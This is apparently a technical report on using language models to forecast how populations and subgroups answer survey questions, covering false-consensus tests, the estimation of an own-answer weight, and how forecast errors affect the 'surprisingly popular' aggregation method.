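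Hu and colleagues' comparison with base models indicates that post-trained models forecast answers better on lopsided questions than on divided ones. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* points to a related weakness. On 22 questions that were new to that year's survey, the model's forecasts ranked the questions by average answer fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.71, compared with 0.22 when using the most similar question from the previous year. The forecasts were worse at ranking the questions by how much people's answers varied, with a correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.43 for the previous year's question. For a yes/no question, the average is the share of YES, so this weakness matters mainly when there are several options.

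Because these questions were new, a familiar topic may matter more than familiar wording, but 22 questions from one survey are too few to establish that.

Forecasts for subgroups are somewhat worse than forecasts for a whole population. Hu and colleagues had five strong models forecast the same questions for everyone and then for people with a particular attribute. All five models did worse on the groups, by 1.3 to 4.6 points. The loss depended heavily on the attribute:

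| Groups defined by | Average change in score |
|---|---|
| Religious practice | −9.9 |
| Political affiliation or ideology | −5.0 |
| Religious affiliation | −4.8 |
| Income or social standing | −4.5 |
| Education | −2.6 |
| Age | −1.5 |
| Gender | −1.2 |

Hu and colleagues deliberately chose questions on which groups differed a lot, so the losses on typical questions are probably smaller. They had to leave out combinations such as young religious women because the surveys had too few respondents in each to measure the real shares reliably. An operator usually has no tested forecast for such small groups and no good way to test one.

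The evidence on non-Western countries is fairly weak. Chen and colleagues found divergences two to four times as large on the World Values Survey (WVS) as on the General Social Survey (GSS), but many of the WVS questions have ten-point scales, while the GSS questions have two to four options. The longer scales could explain much of the difference.

Zerhoudi's results allow a cleaner comparison because people in all 12 countries, including the United States, Germany, Japan, Kenya, Pakistan and Jordan, answered the same questions. Of the error that the six models shared, 65% was constant across countries. If the models overestimated the share of people giving an answer in Germany, they usually overestimated it in Kenya too. This fits with his finding that the average error for the difference between two countries was 17 points, less than the 20 points for a single country's share. If the errors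 in the two countries had been unrelated, the error in the difference should have been larger.

Much of the error that looks like ignorance of a particular country therefore comes from misjudging the question. However, 21% of the total error variance was shared by the models and varied between countries. This part could still be concentrated in countries that appear less in the models' training data.

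### When a stereotype is informative

People usually defend stereotypes in forecasting by arguing that groups really do differ, so a forecaster who ignores group membership loses information. The data partly support this. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, the model's forecasts of differences between jurisdictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the real differences, compared with only 0.21 for the most similar question from the previous year.

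Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, tested how well Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 forecast the answers of groups such as an age band in a particular country. He gave the models the national shares for each question and asked for the group's shares, so they only had to judge how the group differed. In 382 cases where the difference was too large to be sampling noise, the models repeated the national figure 14 to 20% of the time. When they changed the figure, they moved it in the right direction 87 to 88% of the time.

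These adjustments also made the forecasts more accurate. On 2,145 group results from later survey releases, using the national shares for every group gave a total variation distance of 0.051. The Claude models reduced this by about a quarter, to between 0.037 and 0.039. Most of their accuracy still came from the national figures in the prompt, which were already close to the groups' actual answers.

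Imam also tested something close to a pure stereotype. For each group, a statistical model calculated how the group had typically differed from the country on earlier questions with the same answer format, and added that difference to the national shares. On the same 2,145 results, this reduced the error by only 2%. Knowing how a group generally differs from the country therefore helped very little compared with knowing how it would respond to the particular question.

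These results warrant caution because Imam runs a company that sells a competing model. He also doesn't name the surveys in his training data, so nobody can reproduce the results exactly. About 85% of the later results were for questions that had appeared in earlier surveys, so the Claude models may have seen how the same groups answered before. But Imam has no commercial reason to make Claude look good, and Claude did better than his own model in these results.

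A forecast that gets the direction of a group difference right can still be less accurate than using the national share, if it exaggerates the difference enough. Suppose a group's real share is *d* points above the national share and the model forecasts *k* × *d* points above it. The model's error is |*k* − 1| × *d* and the error from using the national share is *d*, so the model's forecast is more accurate only if *k* is less than 2. For example, if the group is really 5 points above the national share, a forecast of 10 points above has the same 5-point error as using the national share.

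Mistakes about direction make the limit stricter. If the model gets the direction right seven times out of eight, as the Claude models roughly did when they moved, the average squared error is

7/8 × (*k* − 1)² + 1/8 × (*k* + 1)² = *k*² − 1.5*k* + 1,

in units of *d*². Ignoring the group gives 1, so the forecast helps only if *k* is below 1.5. The best value of *k* is 0.75, which means forecasting differences a quarter smaller than the real ones. This calculation assumes that mistakes about direction are equally common for large and small differences. They are probably more common for small ones, where they do less harm, so the real limit is likely to be somewhat higher than 1.5.

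Simulated people often exaggerate the gaps between groups by more than even the more generous limit of 2. With single answers from Sonnet 4.6, Chen and colleagues found a median gap between groups 2.3 times the real one on the GSS and 2.5 times on the WVS. For example, real people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, but Sonnet's simulated people differed by 74 points. In 28% of Sonnet's WVS comparisons, and in up to 41% for other models, real people's answers differed by no more than 10 points between groups while simulated people's answers differed by at least 25, so a forecast that ignored the groups would have been more accurate.

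## Testing for a skew toward the model's own answer

A model may also forecast a larger share for its own answer than the evidence warrants. This own-answer skew pulls the average forecast toward the observed share, which shrinks the surprise gap that SP relies on. The skew is hard to test for because a respondent's own answer is real evidence about how others will answer, so some of the higher forecast may be justified.

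### How much projection is rational

Psychologists call the human version of this skew the false consensus effect. In *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977), Ross, Greene and House gave each of 320 Stanford students one of four short stories that end in a choice. In one story, a supermarket asks a shopper to sign a release so that it can use his filmed comments in a commercial. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each option, then gave their own choice. Those who would sign expected 75.6% of their peers to sign, while those who would refuse expected 57.3%. The gap averaged 17.2 points across the four stories. *False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, cites a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall.

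Ross and colleagues took the gap as a sign of bias, but Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that it could be rational. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, explain his argument with an urn of red and blue chips in which every mix of colours is equally likely. After drawing *n* chips, of which *k* are blue, the best estimate of the blue share is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Someone who draws a single blue chip should estimate 2/3, and someone who draws a single red chip should estimate 1/3. Their estimates differ by 33 points, but neither has made a mistake. Respondents who know nothing else about a question can likewise treat their own answer as a sample of one.

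The students' 17-point gap is about half of that. But they presumably knew something about their peers, and the more respondents already know, the less their own answer should affect their forecast. If that knowledge is equivalent to *m* observed answers, with the "every mix is equally likely" assumption counting as two, the rational gap is 1/(*m* + 1), which is 33 points for *m* = 2, 17 points for *m* = 5 and 5 points for *m* = 20. We therefore can't infer a bias from the size of the gap unless we know *m*. In the Philadelphia example, the YES and NO camps' ideal forecasts differ by 15 points.

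Krueger and Clement look at forecast errors instead. Over many questions, a rational respondent's errors should be unrelated to which answer they gave. Suppose 70% of people like actors A and B, and 30% like C and D. Someone who likes A, B and C might forecast 80% for each of those three and 20% for D. The errors are +10, +10, +50 and −10 points. They have a correlation of 0.66 with the person's own likes, so the forecasts favour those likes too much. If the same person forecasts 60% for each of the three and 40% for D, the errors are −10, −10, +30 and +10, and the correlation is −0.17. These forecasts don't favour the person's likes too much, even though they are still higher for the actors the person likes.

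Krueger and Clement used this measure on 122 students who forecast how many American adults would agree with each of 40 statements about themselves, such as "I like poetry." The average correlation was 0.16, so the students projected somewhat more than they should have. Neither explaining the bias to them nor showing them the true figure after each forecast removed it. Still, projecting made the forecasts more accurate. Their correlation with the true shares was weak (0.07), and it fell to almost zero (0.01) after controlling for the students' own answers.

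The effect that Ross and colleagues found looks much smaller by this standard. Averaged over the four stories, students forecast that 61% of their peers would choose the same option as they did, when 56% actually did. The excess is about 5 points, but four stories are too few to put much weight on it. Students who preferred to write papers individually underestimated how many peers agreed with them, forecasting 67% when the figure was 80%.

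Errors among people in the minority are easy to mistake for bias. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes a study of an old game show in which contestants estimated how many audience members could answer trivia questions. Contestants who knew an answer overestimated how many others knew it, especially when few did. But a perfectly rational person with no information beyond their own answer forecasts that 67% of people share it, whether the true share is 10% or 90%. That forecast is 57 points too high in the first case and 23 points too low in the second. A test that includes only questions on which the respondent is in the minority will therefore make even a perfectly rational person appear biased.

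### The 2025 study of false consensus in language models

*People will agree what I think* (Choi, Hong and Kim, 2024) tested whether language models show the same effect. The experiments ran between February and June 2024 on GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 2 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, all now several generations old. The final version of the paper appeared in April 2025 in the findings volume of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

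Choi and colleagues used the four Stanford stories and had each model play 40 students, half Korean and half European American, with equal numbers of men and women. When the models could choose freely, nearly all 40 characters often made the same choice. GPT-4, for example, chose an individual paper every time. This left too few characters who had made the other choice for a comparison, so the researchers inserted each option in turn into the conversation as if the model had just chosen it. They then asked the model what percentage of the character's peers would choose each option.

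The table shows how many points higher the forecast for an option was when the model had supposedly chosen it.

| Story | GPT-4 | Claude 3 | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Stanford students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term paper | 0.3 | 20.0 | 11.3 | 0.9 | 21.5 |
| Supermarket | 8.3 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 40.5 | 18.3 |
| Traffic ticket | 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.3 | 20.1 |
| Space programme | 20.0 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 3.3 | 8.9 |

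The last figure for the students comes from Ross and colleagues' own results. Choi and colleagues give 17.2 for that story, but 17.2 is the students' average over all four stories.

Choi and colleagues conclude that the models show the false consensus effect, since each had a statistically significant gap in three of the four stories. But significance means little here because they set the temperature to zero and varied only the characters' names, genders and cultures. The replies were therefore nearly identical, and even Llama 2's one-point gap counted as significant. The average gap was 10.6 points, compared with 17.2 for the students. Only Mixtral's 40.5 exceeds the 33 points that a respondent with no other information could justify. The models probably did have other information, so smaller gaps could also be too large, but the study has no true answer shares to check them against.

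The character's culture sometimes had a large effect. In the supermarket story, GPT-4's gap was 15.5 points for Korean characters and 1.0 for American ones. Gender made a significant difference in only 2 of 16 comparisons.

In a second study, Choi and colleagues varied the prompt in two ways. They added an argument for the choice, an argument against it, or irrelevant reasoning. They also asked the model to give reasons with its forecast, to reason before forecasting, or to reason and then reconsider its reasoning before forecasting. The next table averages the gaps over the four models for the two stories they discuss in most detail.

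| Prompt | Supermarket | Space programme |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 18.8 | 12.6 |
| Argument for the choice | 29.2 | 11.3 |
| Argument against the choice | −18.8 | −4.4 |
| Irrelevant reasoning | 31.1 | 13.4 |
| Reasons with the forecast | 16.7 | 14.2 |
| Reasoning first | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| Reasoning, then reconsidering | 20.0 | 4.5 |

Having the models reason before answering cut the average gap by more than half in both stories, but it didn't help every model. In the space story, GPT-4's gap fell from 20.0 to 0.3, while Claude's rose from 9.1 to 15.9.

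Choi and colleagues also count the argument against the choice as a way to reduce the effect, but in the supermarket story it reversed the gap without shrinking it. The models seem to have followed whichever argument they were given. A model's own reasoning could sway its forecast in the same way if that reasoning is still in its context.

Later work hasn't settled how large the effect is in current models. In *HumanStudy-Bench*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) reran 12 classic studies, including the false consensus experiment, with 10 newer models. Across all 12 studies, the models' results matched the human results only to a limited and inconsistent degree, and larger models weren't reliably better. The benchmark's scores measure whether simulated participants reproduce the human effect, so a model could score well by projecting its own answers onto others as much as people do, even if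 that is too much.

Famous experiments are also risky test material, because descriptions of them appear in models' training data. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, reran the Asch conformity experiment, in which a group unanimously gives an obviously wrong answer before the participant responds. The open model gpt-oss-120B conformed in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment and in none when it didn't. When Bose replaced the textbook task with invented material but still named the experiment, the model conformed in 39.2% of trials. Two Llama models hardly conformed under either prompt. Bose didn't test false consensus, but an operator testing for it would be wise to write new questions and leave the name of the effect out of the prompt.

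### Estimating the own-answer weight

The own-answer weight, *w*, measures how far a forecast lies from the true share in the direction of the model's own answers:

forecast = (1 − *w*) × true share + *w* × own-answer rate,

which gives

*w* = (forecast − true share) / (own-answer rate − true share).

The own-answer rate is the share of the model's runs that give the answer in question. Suppose 40% of people answer YES, the model answers YES in 90% of its runs, and its average forecast for people is 60%. Then the weight *w* is (60 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.4, so the forecast is two fifths of the way from the true share to the own-answer rate. A weight of 0 means that the forecast matches the true share, and a weight of 1 means that the model in effect forecasts its own answers.

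To estimate the weight:

1. Write a large set of questions, ideally a hundred or more, and include many on which the model is likely to differ from the population.
2. Ask the model each question at least 25 times in separate conversations, using both option orders, and record the own-answer rate.
3. Collect forecasts in fresh conversations that don't contain the model's answer, and average them for each question.
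4. Poll the reference population to get the true shares.
5. For each question, subtract the true share from the forecast and from the own-answer rate. Regress the first difference on the second. The slope is the estimate of *w*.

A single question isn't enough to show a skew, because other errors can produce the same number. The invented forecasts below come from two models with the same own-answer rates. One gives its own answer a true weight of 0.4, while the other has no skew but moves its forecasts halfway toward 50%.

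| True share | Own-answer rate | Skewed forecast | *w* | Compressed forecast | Apparent *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 90% | 60% | 0.4 | 45% | 0.10 |
| 70% | 20% | 50% | 0.4 | 60% | 0.20 |
| 30% | 5% | 20% | 0.4 | 40% | −0.40 |
| 55% | 100% | 73% | 0.4 | 52.5% | −0.06 |

The compressed forecasts appear to have a positive weight when the model and the population lean opposite ways, and a negative weight when both lean the same way but the model leans more strongly. A regression through the origin gives a slope of 0.4 for the skewed forecasts and 0.05 for the compressed ones. The regression also gives little influence to questions where the own-answer rate is close to the true share. For those questions, *w* is meaningless because calculating it means dividing by a tiny difference.

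A small poll can create a false skew because the observed share appears in both differences, so its sampling error shifts them in the same direction. If the own-answer rate typically differs from the true share by 30 points, a model with no skew will get an estimated weight of about 0.03 when the poll has 100 respondents and 0.10 when it has 25. For a confidence interval, the operator should resample questions rather than runs, since runs on the same question tend to share their errors.

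Even a well-measured positive weight may be rational. In the Philadelphia example, a YES respondent has an own-answer rate of 100% and forecasts 95% when the true share is 80%. The weight is 15/20 = 0.75, although 95% is the best forecast the respondent could make from their evidence. Any forecaster who doesn't know the true share and sensibly uses their own answer as a clue tends to have a positive weight.

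The operator therefore needs a second figure, based on Krueger and Clement's approach. It is the model's average forecast for the answer it gives most often to each question, minus the average observed share for those answers. If the forecasts average 66% and the observed shares average 58%, the model overestimates agreement with its own answers by 8 points. For the YES respondents on the 17 questions like the Philadelphia one, the errors cancel, so the figure is zero despite the weight of 0.75.

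An excess of 8 points could also arise if the model overestimates the share of the most common answer and usually gives that answer itself. Separating this cause from a skew toward the model's own answer requires changing the model's answer while keeping the question the same.

### Assigning the answer at random

Choi and colleagues' method of inserting an answer into the conversation can test for this skew. Before each forecast, the operator tosses a coin to choose whether to show the model as having answered YES or NO, and then requests the forecast. If the YES forecast averages 68% after an inserted YES and 52% after an inserted NO, the inserted answer shifts the forecast by 16 percentage points. The question's topic, difficulty and familiar options are the same in both conditions, so they can't explain the difference.

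A model that takes the inserted answer for its own has some reason to treat it as evidence of how others will answer, so some effect is reasonable. Two comparison conditions help determine how large it should be.

In one test, the prompt states that a coin toss chose the answer. A random answer gives no evidence about what other respondents think, so it should not change the model's forecast. Any change is a mistake, though it may occur just because the prompt mentions an option, rather than because the model identifies with it.

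The other prompt presents the answer as that of another respondent drawn at random from the reference population. Krueger and Clement did this with people. They asked students how many people would agree with the statement "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", then showed them one other person's answer and let them revise. A student's own answer should count about as much as the other person's, since each is a sample of one. In the revised forecasts, the student's own answer made a difference of 21.2 points and the other person's a difference of 9.5. If a model's forecasts move 16 points with its own inserted answer and 6 with another respondent's, the extra 10 points suggest a skew toward its own answer.

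The operator can also give the model more evidence and check whether its own answer then has less effect on its forecast. Krueger and Clement asked students how many people would agree to walk around a campus wearing a large sign. Students who would have agreed themselves gave estimates about 20 points higher than those who wouldn't. After both groups learned that 20 randomly chosen people had all agreed, their estimates still differed by 15 points, although the rational difference was less than 5. This variant is only for testing, since SP needs forecasts from respondents who haven't seen a tally.

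In a small panel, part of the effect is arithmetic, because the model's own answer counts toward the share it is forecasting. Switching that answer from NO to YES raises the true share of YES answers by 20 percentage points in a panel of five, but by only 0.8 points in a panel of 125.

The inserted answer must be one that the model might plausibly give. If the model normally answers that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, it may treat an inserted "YES, Philadelphia" as a slip and correct it, or as a sign that the question is confusing. Questions that the model already answers differently from run to run are safer. The test also detects only the influence of an answer that appears in the conversation. A model's forecasts might be skewed toward the answer it would give even in a fresh conversation, and only a comparison with the true shares would reveal this.

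### Skew, shared beliefs and famous options

The same forecast can be skewed toward the model's own answer for one population and away from it for another. Suppose a model answers YES in 90% of its runs and forecasts that 60% of others will answer YES. If 40% of people answer YES, the forecast is 20 points too high. For a panel of other models that answers YES 75% of the time, it is 15 points too low, and the model should have relied more on its own answer.

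This happens because a model isn't a random member of the human population. Its answer may be weak evidence of what people think, but it can be strong evidence of how other models will answer, since models often answer alike. An operator can measure how informative the model's answers are by regressing the true shares on the own-answer rates, separately for each population. Suppose that for every 10-point rise in the model's own-answer rate, the YES share rises by 1 point among people and by 6 points among the panel of models. If the model has no other information about the questions, its forecasts should have the same slopes. A correction estimated on people could therefore make forecasts about models worse.

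A model's answers and forecasts can also agree because one belief influences both. A model might answer that Philadelphia is the capital because the city is famous, and forecast that most people will say so for the same reason. Its own-answer rate and forecast would both be high even if neither affected the other. If the forecast stays high after an inserted NO, the city's fame is the more likely explanation. Comparing models that disagree on the question can help too, since a belief that everyone picks the famous city should also raise the forecasts of models that answer NO.

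Krueger and Clement faced a similar problem, because people tend to claim desirable traits and also attribute them to others. They had participants rate how desirable each statement was, and controlling for those ratings left the bias essentially unchanged. For factual questions, an operator could similarly control for how well known each option is, using a measure such as a city's population.

Vague questions also complicate the test. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) reports a larger false consensus effect on questions that leave more room for interpretation. Two respondents who read a question differently may each forecast correctly for the question as they understand it. The space story in Choi and colleagues' study may have this problem, because it describes a proposal to spend more on space but then offers a vote for or against a "cutback".

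When a question asks what people believe about others, a good forecast should account for people's tendency to project their own views. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* finds that models reproduce people's tendency to judge others' willingness to pay for climate action by their own. This result is not evidence that models lean toward their own answers, because in that task they are predicting a human bias.

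## How forecast errors change the surprisingly popular answer

With two options, forecasts affect SP only through their average. An error therefore changes the selected answer only if it moves the average forecast to the other side of the observed share. Whether a skew toward one's own answer does this depends on which respondents have the skew and how strong it is.

SP can go wrong in two directions, which two invented questions can illustrate. In the Philadelphia example, which Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also use to explain SP, 80% of respondents wrongly answer YES. The YES camp forecasts 95% YES, the NO camp forecasts 80%, and the average forecast is 92%. In the other example, 80% correctly answer YES when asked whether Denver is the capital of Colorado, and the average forecast is 75%. SP gets both questions right, selecting NO for Philadelphia by 12 points and YES for Denver by 5.

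The table shows how large a forecast error must be to make SP select the wrong answer. These thresholds are calculated from the invented numbers and are not experimental results.

| Error in the forecasts | Philadelphia goes wrong if | Denver goes wrong if |
|---|---|---|
| The same error in every forecast of YES | it is more than 12 points too low | it is more than 5 points too high |
| Own-answer skew of equal strength in both camps | never | never |
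| Own-answer skew in the NO camp only | that camp's forecast of YES falls below 20% | never |
| Own-answer skew in the YES camp only | never | that camp's forecast of YES rises by more than 6.25 points |
| Compression toward 50% | the weight on 50% exceeds 0.29 | never |
| Exaggeration | never | distances from 50% grow by a factor of more than 1.2 |

### The same error in every forecast

If every forecast of YES is too low by the same number of points, so is the average. The SP answer changes once this error exceeds the surprise gap.

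Real gaps can be as small as these. Among the MIT students mentioned earlier, the gap was 10 points for Philadelphia and 5 for Columbia. In Zerhoudi's test on international surveys, language models' forecasts of an answer's share were off by about 20 points. Some of that may be legitimate uncertainty, but a shared error half that size would be enough to cancel either gap.

An error in only one camp's forecasts shifts the average forecast in proportion to the camp's size. To flip the Philadelphia result, either the YES camp's forecast would have to be 12 / 0.80 = 15 points too low, or the NO camp's would have to be 12 / 0.20 = 60 points too low.

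### Own-answer skew

Suppose a skew moves each camp's forecast a fraction λ of the way toward complete agreement with that camp. The YES camp's forecast of the share answering YES moves toward 100%, and the NO camp's moves toward 0%.

Let *s* be the observed YES share, *y* and *n* the two camps' forecasts without the skew, and *f* = *s* × *y* + (1 − *s*) × *n* their average. With the skew, the average becomes

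*s* × [(1 − λ)*y* + λ] + (1 − *s*) × (1 − λ)*n* = (1 − λ)*f* + λ*s*.

Subtracting this from *s* gives

new gap = (1 − λ) × (*s* − *f*).

The skew multiplies the gap by 1 − λ, so it can shrink the gap to zero but can't reverse it. In the Philadelphia example with λ = 0.5, people who answer YES forecast 97.5% YES, and people who answer NO forecast 40%. The average forecast is 86%, so the gap halves from 12 points to 6.

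SP still selects NO, but it now takes only half as large an error of another kind to flip the result.

If the strengths differ, the skew can flip the result by itself. When only the NO camp is skewed, the result flips if that camp's forecast of YES falls from 80% to below 20%, which requires a λ above 0.75. That is a large skew, but a NO camp that didn't realise how many people were mistaken could be that skewed, as in the earlier example where it forecast 10%.

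A skew in the YES camp offsets the NO camp's skew only slightly, because a forecast of 95% can't rise much. Even if the YES camp's λ is 0.4, the result flips once the NO camp's λ exceeds 0.85, which puts the NO camp's forecast below 12%.

"Equal strength" here means that both camps move the same fraction of the remaining distance toward their own answers. If they instead move the same number of points, the larger camp outweighs the smaller one. In the Denver example, a 10-point move by each camp raises the average forecast by 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 = 6 points, from 75% to 81%. This is above the actual 80%, so SP wrongly selects NO. An operator who has measured the skew in points, for example by inserting answers at random, therefore can't assume it is harmless.

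Equal and opposite shifts in the two camps' forecasts, measured in percentage points, cancel out when the camps are the same size. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* cites an experiment in which about half of the students agreed to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Those who agreed forecast that 61% of other students would, and those who refused forecast 30%. The average is 45.5%. If each forecast moved 10 points toward the other, to 51% and 40%, the average would still be 45.5%.

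Using the median forecast instead of the mean protects against skewed forecasts from a minority. Schoenebeck and Tao use the median in their voting method, mainly to discourage manipulation. In the Philadelphia example, the median is the YES camp's 95% whatever the NO camp forecasts. The drawback is that when the majority is right, its forecast is closer to the observed share than the minority's, so the median leaves a smaller gap between the forecast and the observed share than the mean does.

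### Compression toward 50%

Compression replaces each forecast with a weighted average of the original and 50%. If the weight on 50% is *c*, the Philadelphia average becomes 92 − 42*c*. This average falls below the observed 80%, flipping the result, when *c* exceeds 12/42, or 0.286. This is also the fraction of missing forecasts at which filling the gaps with 50% flipped the result. The MIT students' result was a little more robust, with a threshold of 10/27, or 0.37, because their average forecast of YES was 77% and the observed share was 67%.

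As *c* approaches 1, the threshold for selecting YES approaches 50%, and SP becomes a majority vote. So if compression changes SP's answer, it changes it to the majority's. SP still gets the Denver question right, because compression lowers the average forecast from 75% and widens the gap. But when the majority is wrong, compression can stop SP from correcting it.

People often give forecasts close to 50%. Prelec and colleagues found that the proportion of individual forecasts between 40% and 60% was 19% among art professionals, 29% among the students who judged art, 36% in the state capital studies and 56% in the trivia study. Many of these forecasts may be sensible, because some questions divide people evenly. But forecasts near 50% from respondents who found the task too hard have the same effect as missing forecasts filled in with 50%.

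Random noise can also pull the average forecast toward the middle. A forecast can't exceed 100%, so when the rational forecast is close to 100%, upward errors have less room than downward ones. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* allows for this by drawing forecasts from a bell curve cut off at 0% and 100%.

As a simpler example, suppose that half of each Philadelphia camp forecasts 20 points too high and the other half 20 points too low, with forecasts capped at 100%. The YES camp's forecasts are then 100% and 75%, and the NO camp's are 100% and 60%. The overall average is 86%, so the gap shrinks from 12 points to 6. With errors of 40 points, the average is 76%, and SP selects the wrong answer. Adding respondents doesn't help, because their forecasts are also capped at 100%.

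### Exaggeration

Exaggerated forecasts make the majority's answer look less popular than forecast, which moves SP toward the minority's answer.

On the Philadelphia question, exaggeration appears to help. If every respondent forecast 100% for YES, the gap in favour of NO would grow from 12 points to 20. On the Denver question, 80% are right and the average forecast is 75%, so an upward error of 6 points would make SP select the wrong answer.

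If exaggeration multiplies each forecast's distance from 50% by *k*, the average Denver forecast is (50 + 25*k*)%, which exceeds 80% when *k* is above 1.2. An operator can check for this much exaggeration by regressing observed shares on forecasts. If the forecasts have no other error, a *k* of 1.2 gives a slope of 1/1.2, or 0.83. The compression that reverses the Philadelphia result gives a slope of 1.4.

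Exaggerated forecasts are usually more dangerous than compressed ones, because majorities are usually right. In simulations with ideal respondents, Prelec and colleagues found that majority vote was right on 86% of questions. With completely compressed forecasts, SP would match that figure. If everyone forecast 100% for the majority's answer, SP would always select the minority's answer and be right on only 14% of questions.

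A set of trick questions can hide this problem. If the majority is wrong on every test question, SP looks better the more the forecasters exaggerate. An operator should therefore include plenty of ordinary questions that the panel answers correctly.

### Sampling error

Too few answers can cause mistakes even when the forecasts are perfect. With 25 independent answers, an 80% share has a standard error of 8 points. The Philadelphia gap is only 1.5 times that, and the Denver gap is smaller than one standard error.

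Suppose the average forecasts stay at 92% and 75%, as they would if the operator collected many forecasts separately. SP selects YES for Philadelphia if at least 24 of the 25 answers are YES, which has a probability of about 3%. The probability of exactly 23, which is a tie, is another 7%. For Denver, SP selects NO if 18 or fewer answers are YES, which has a probability of 22%.

With 125 independent answers, the standard error falls to 3.6 points and the chance of a wrong answer on the Denver question falls to about 8%. But five models with 25 runs each provide fewer than 125 independent answers.

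Schoenebeck and Tao prove an upper limit on the probability that their voting method gives a wrong result. The limit falls exponentially as the number of voters grows, at a rate that depends on the square of the margin between the forecasts and the possible shares. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the number of voters needed for the same guarantee.

### When SP fails with people

Sports and election forecasts are a harder test of SP than state capitals. *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* (Rutchick, Ross and colleagues, 2020) reports three studies in which people predicted results and estimated how many other participants agreed with them. It compares everyone's predictions with those of "tested experts", who had scored well on a knowledge quiz. The basketball participants came mainly from online fan and betting forums, so that whole group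 was fairly expert.

| Predictions | Group | Majority vote correct | SP correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | All participants | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| 216 American football games | Tested experts | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| 110 US election races | All participants | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| 110 US election races | Self-rated experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| 110 US election races | Tested experts | 79.6% | 82.7% |
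| 465 basketball games | Mostly fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

Rutchick and colleagues suggest that experts are better at judging what other people know. The football results offer some support. Limiting the sample to tested experts increased the number of games SP got right by 19, and the number majority vote got right by 11. If the experts had only voted better, there would be less reason for SP to gain more than majority vote.

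The differences are small, however. SP's lead among the football experts was 2.5 games out of 216, with ties counting as half. The study doesn't report how accurate the forecasts of agreement were, so it can't show that better forecasts caused the improvement. In the full football sample, individuals picked the winner only 52.8% of the time, so there was little knowledge for any method to use.

Sampling error may explain much of SP's poor result with self-rated experts. The 32 experts each predicted 25 of the 110 races, so each race had about seven predictions on average. With seven predictions and a true share of 80%, the standard error of the observed share is 15 percentage points.

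Rutchick and colleagues designed their football study to replicate one by Lee, Danileiko and Vi, which also found that SP did worse than majority vote, even among people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable.

Forecasts can be useful without being detailed. Hosseini and colleagues asked 720 online workers to rank countries by population, films by earnings and paintings by price. The workers didn't give percentages, and in some versions they only named the item they thought most other people would put first. The researchers converted these replies into percentages using two numbers tuned on 15 questions with known answers. On the other 45 questions, SP did better than ordinary voting rules that ignored the forecasts.

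This fits the arithmetic above. SP can tolerate coarse forecasts if their average is about right, and the tuning step helped set that average. An operator who has no questions with known answers can't tune the forecasts this way.

### Unanimous and nearly unanimous panels

If every respondent answers YES, the average forecast of YES can't be higher than the observed 100%, so no set of forecasts can make NO surprisingly popular, even if NO is correct. Prelec and colleagues therefore assume in their proof that some respondents give the wrong answer.

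Giving ties to the second option, as Denisov-Blanch and colleagues do, can make SP select an answer nobody chose. For example, if everyone answers YES and forecasts 100% YES, SP selects NO. The operator should instead report the unanimous answer and note that SP provided no basis for changing it.

More runs help only if some of them give a different answer. If a model answers NO in 2% of its runs, there is a 60% chance that NO will not appear in 25 runs. With 125 runs, the chance is 8%.

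When only one run disagrees, small differences between forecasts decide the result. One NO among 25 answers is a share of 4%, so SP selects NO if the average forecast of NO is 3% and YES if it is 5%. With one NO among 125 answers, the share is 0.8%, so the result can depend on whether the models write 0% or 1%. An isolated NO may also be just a slip.

### Rare options in the ratio rule

The rule for three or more options divides each option's observed share by its implied prior. It is more sensitive to small forecasts because a rare option's implied prior depends almost entirely on them.

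In the earlier example about the capital of Australia, the correct answer, Canberra, had a ratio of 5. If Perth is added as a fourth option and one respondent in 100 chooses it by mistake, the shares become 50% Sydney, 39% Melbourne, 10% Canberra and 1% Perth. The Perth respondent forecasts 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, in the same order.

If everyone else forecasts a share *q* for Perth, its ratio is

0.01 × [(0.50 + 0.30 + 0.10) / *q* + 1].

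Canberra's ratio stays at about 5 throughout.

| Others' forecast for Perth | Ratio for Perth | Selected answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.91 | Canberra |
| 0.5% | 1.81 | Canberra |
| 0.2% | 4.51 | Canberra |
| 0.1% | 9.01 | Perth |
| 0% | infinite | Perth |

If the other respondents forecast 0.1% for Perth instead of 0.2%, one mistaken respondent determines the result. In a two-option question, a difference of 0.1 percentage points would almost never change the result.

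Setting a minimum forecast avoids the infinite ratio, but the choice of minimum can decide the answer. Suppose that everyone else forecasts 0% for Perth, and the operator gives equal shares a 1% weight in every forecast. The lowest possible forecast becomes 0.25%, and Canberra wins with a ratio of 4.4 to Perth's 3.6. If the weight is only 0.1%, Perth's ratio is 36 and Perth wins.

An operator should therefore recalculate the result without any option that fewer than about five respondents chose. If a different answer wins, the result is unstable. Deleting rare options outright would be a mistake, because the only respondents who know the truth may have chosen one of them.

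### Checking whether the answer is stable

For a two-option question, an operator can check the result as follows:

1. Compute the surprise gap. For Philadelphia, it is −12 points for YES, so SP selects NO.
2. Find the smallest error that could account for this selection. It is a shift in the average forecast equal to the size of the gap. Here, the YES forecasts would have to be more than 12 points too high.
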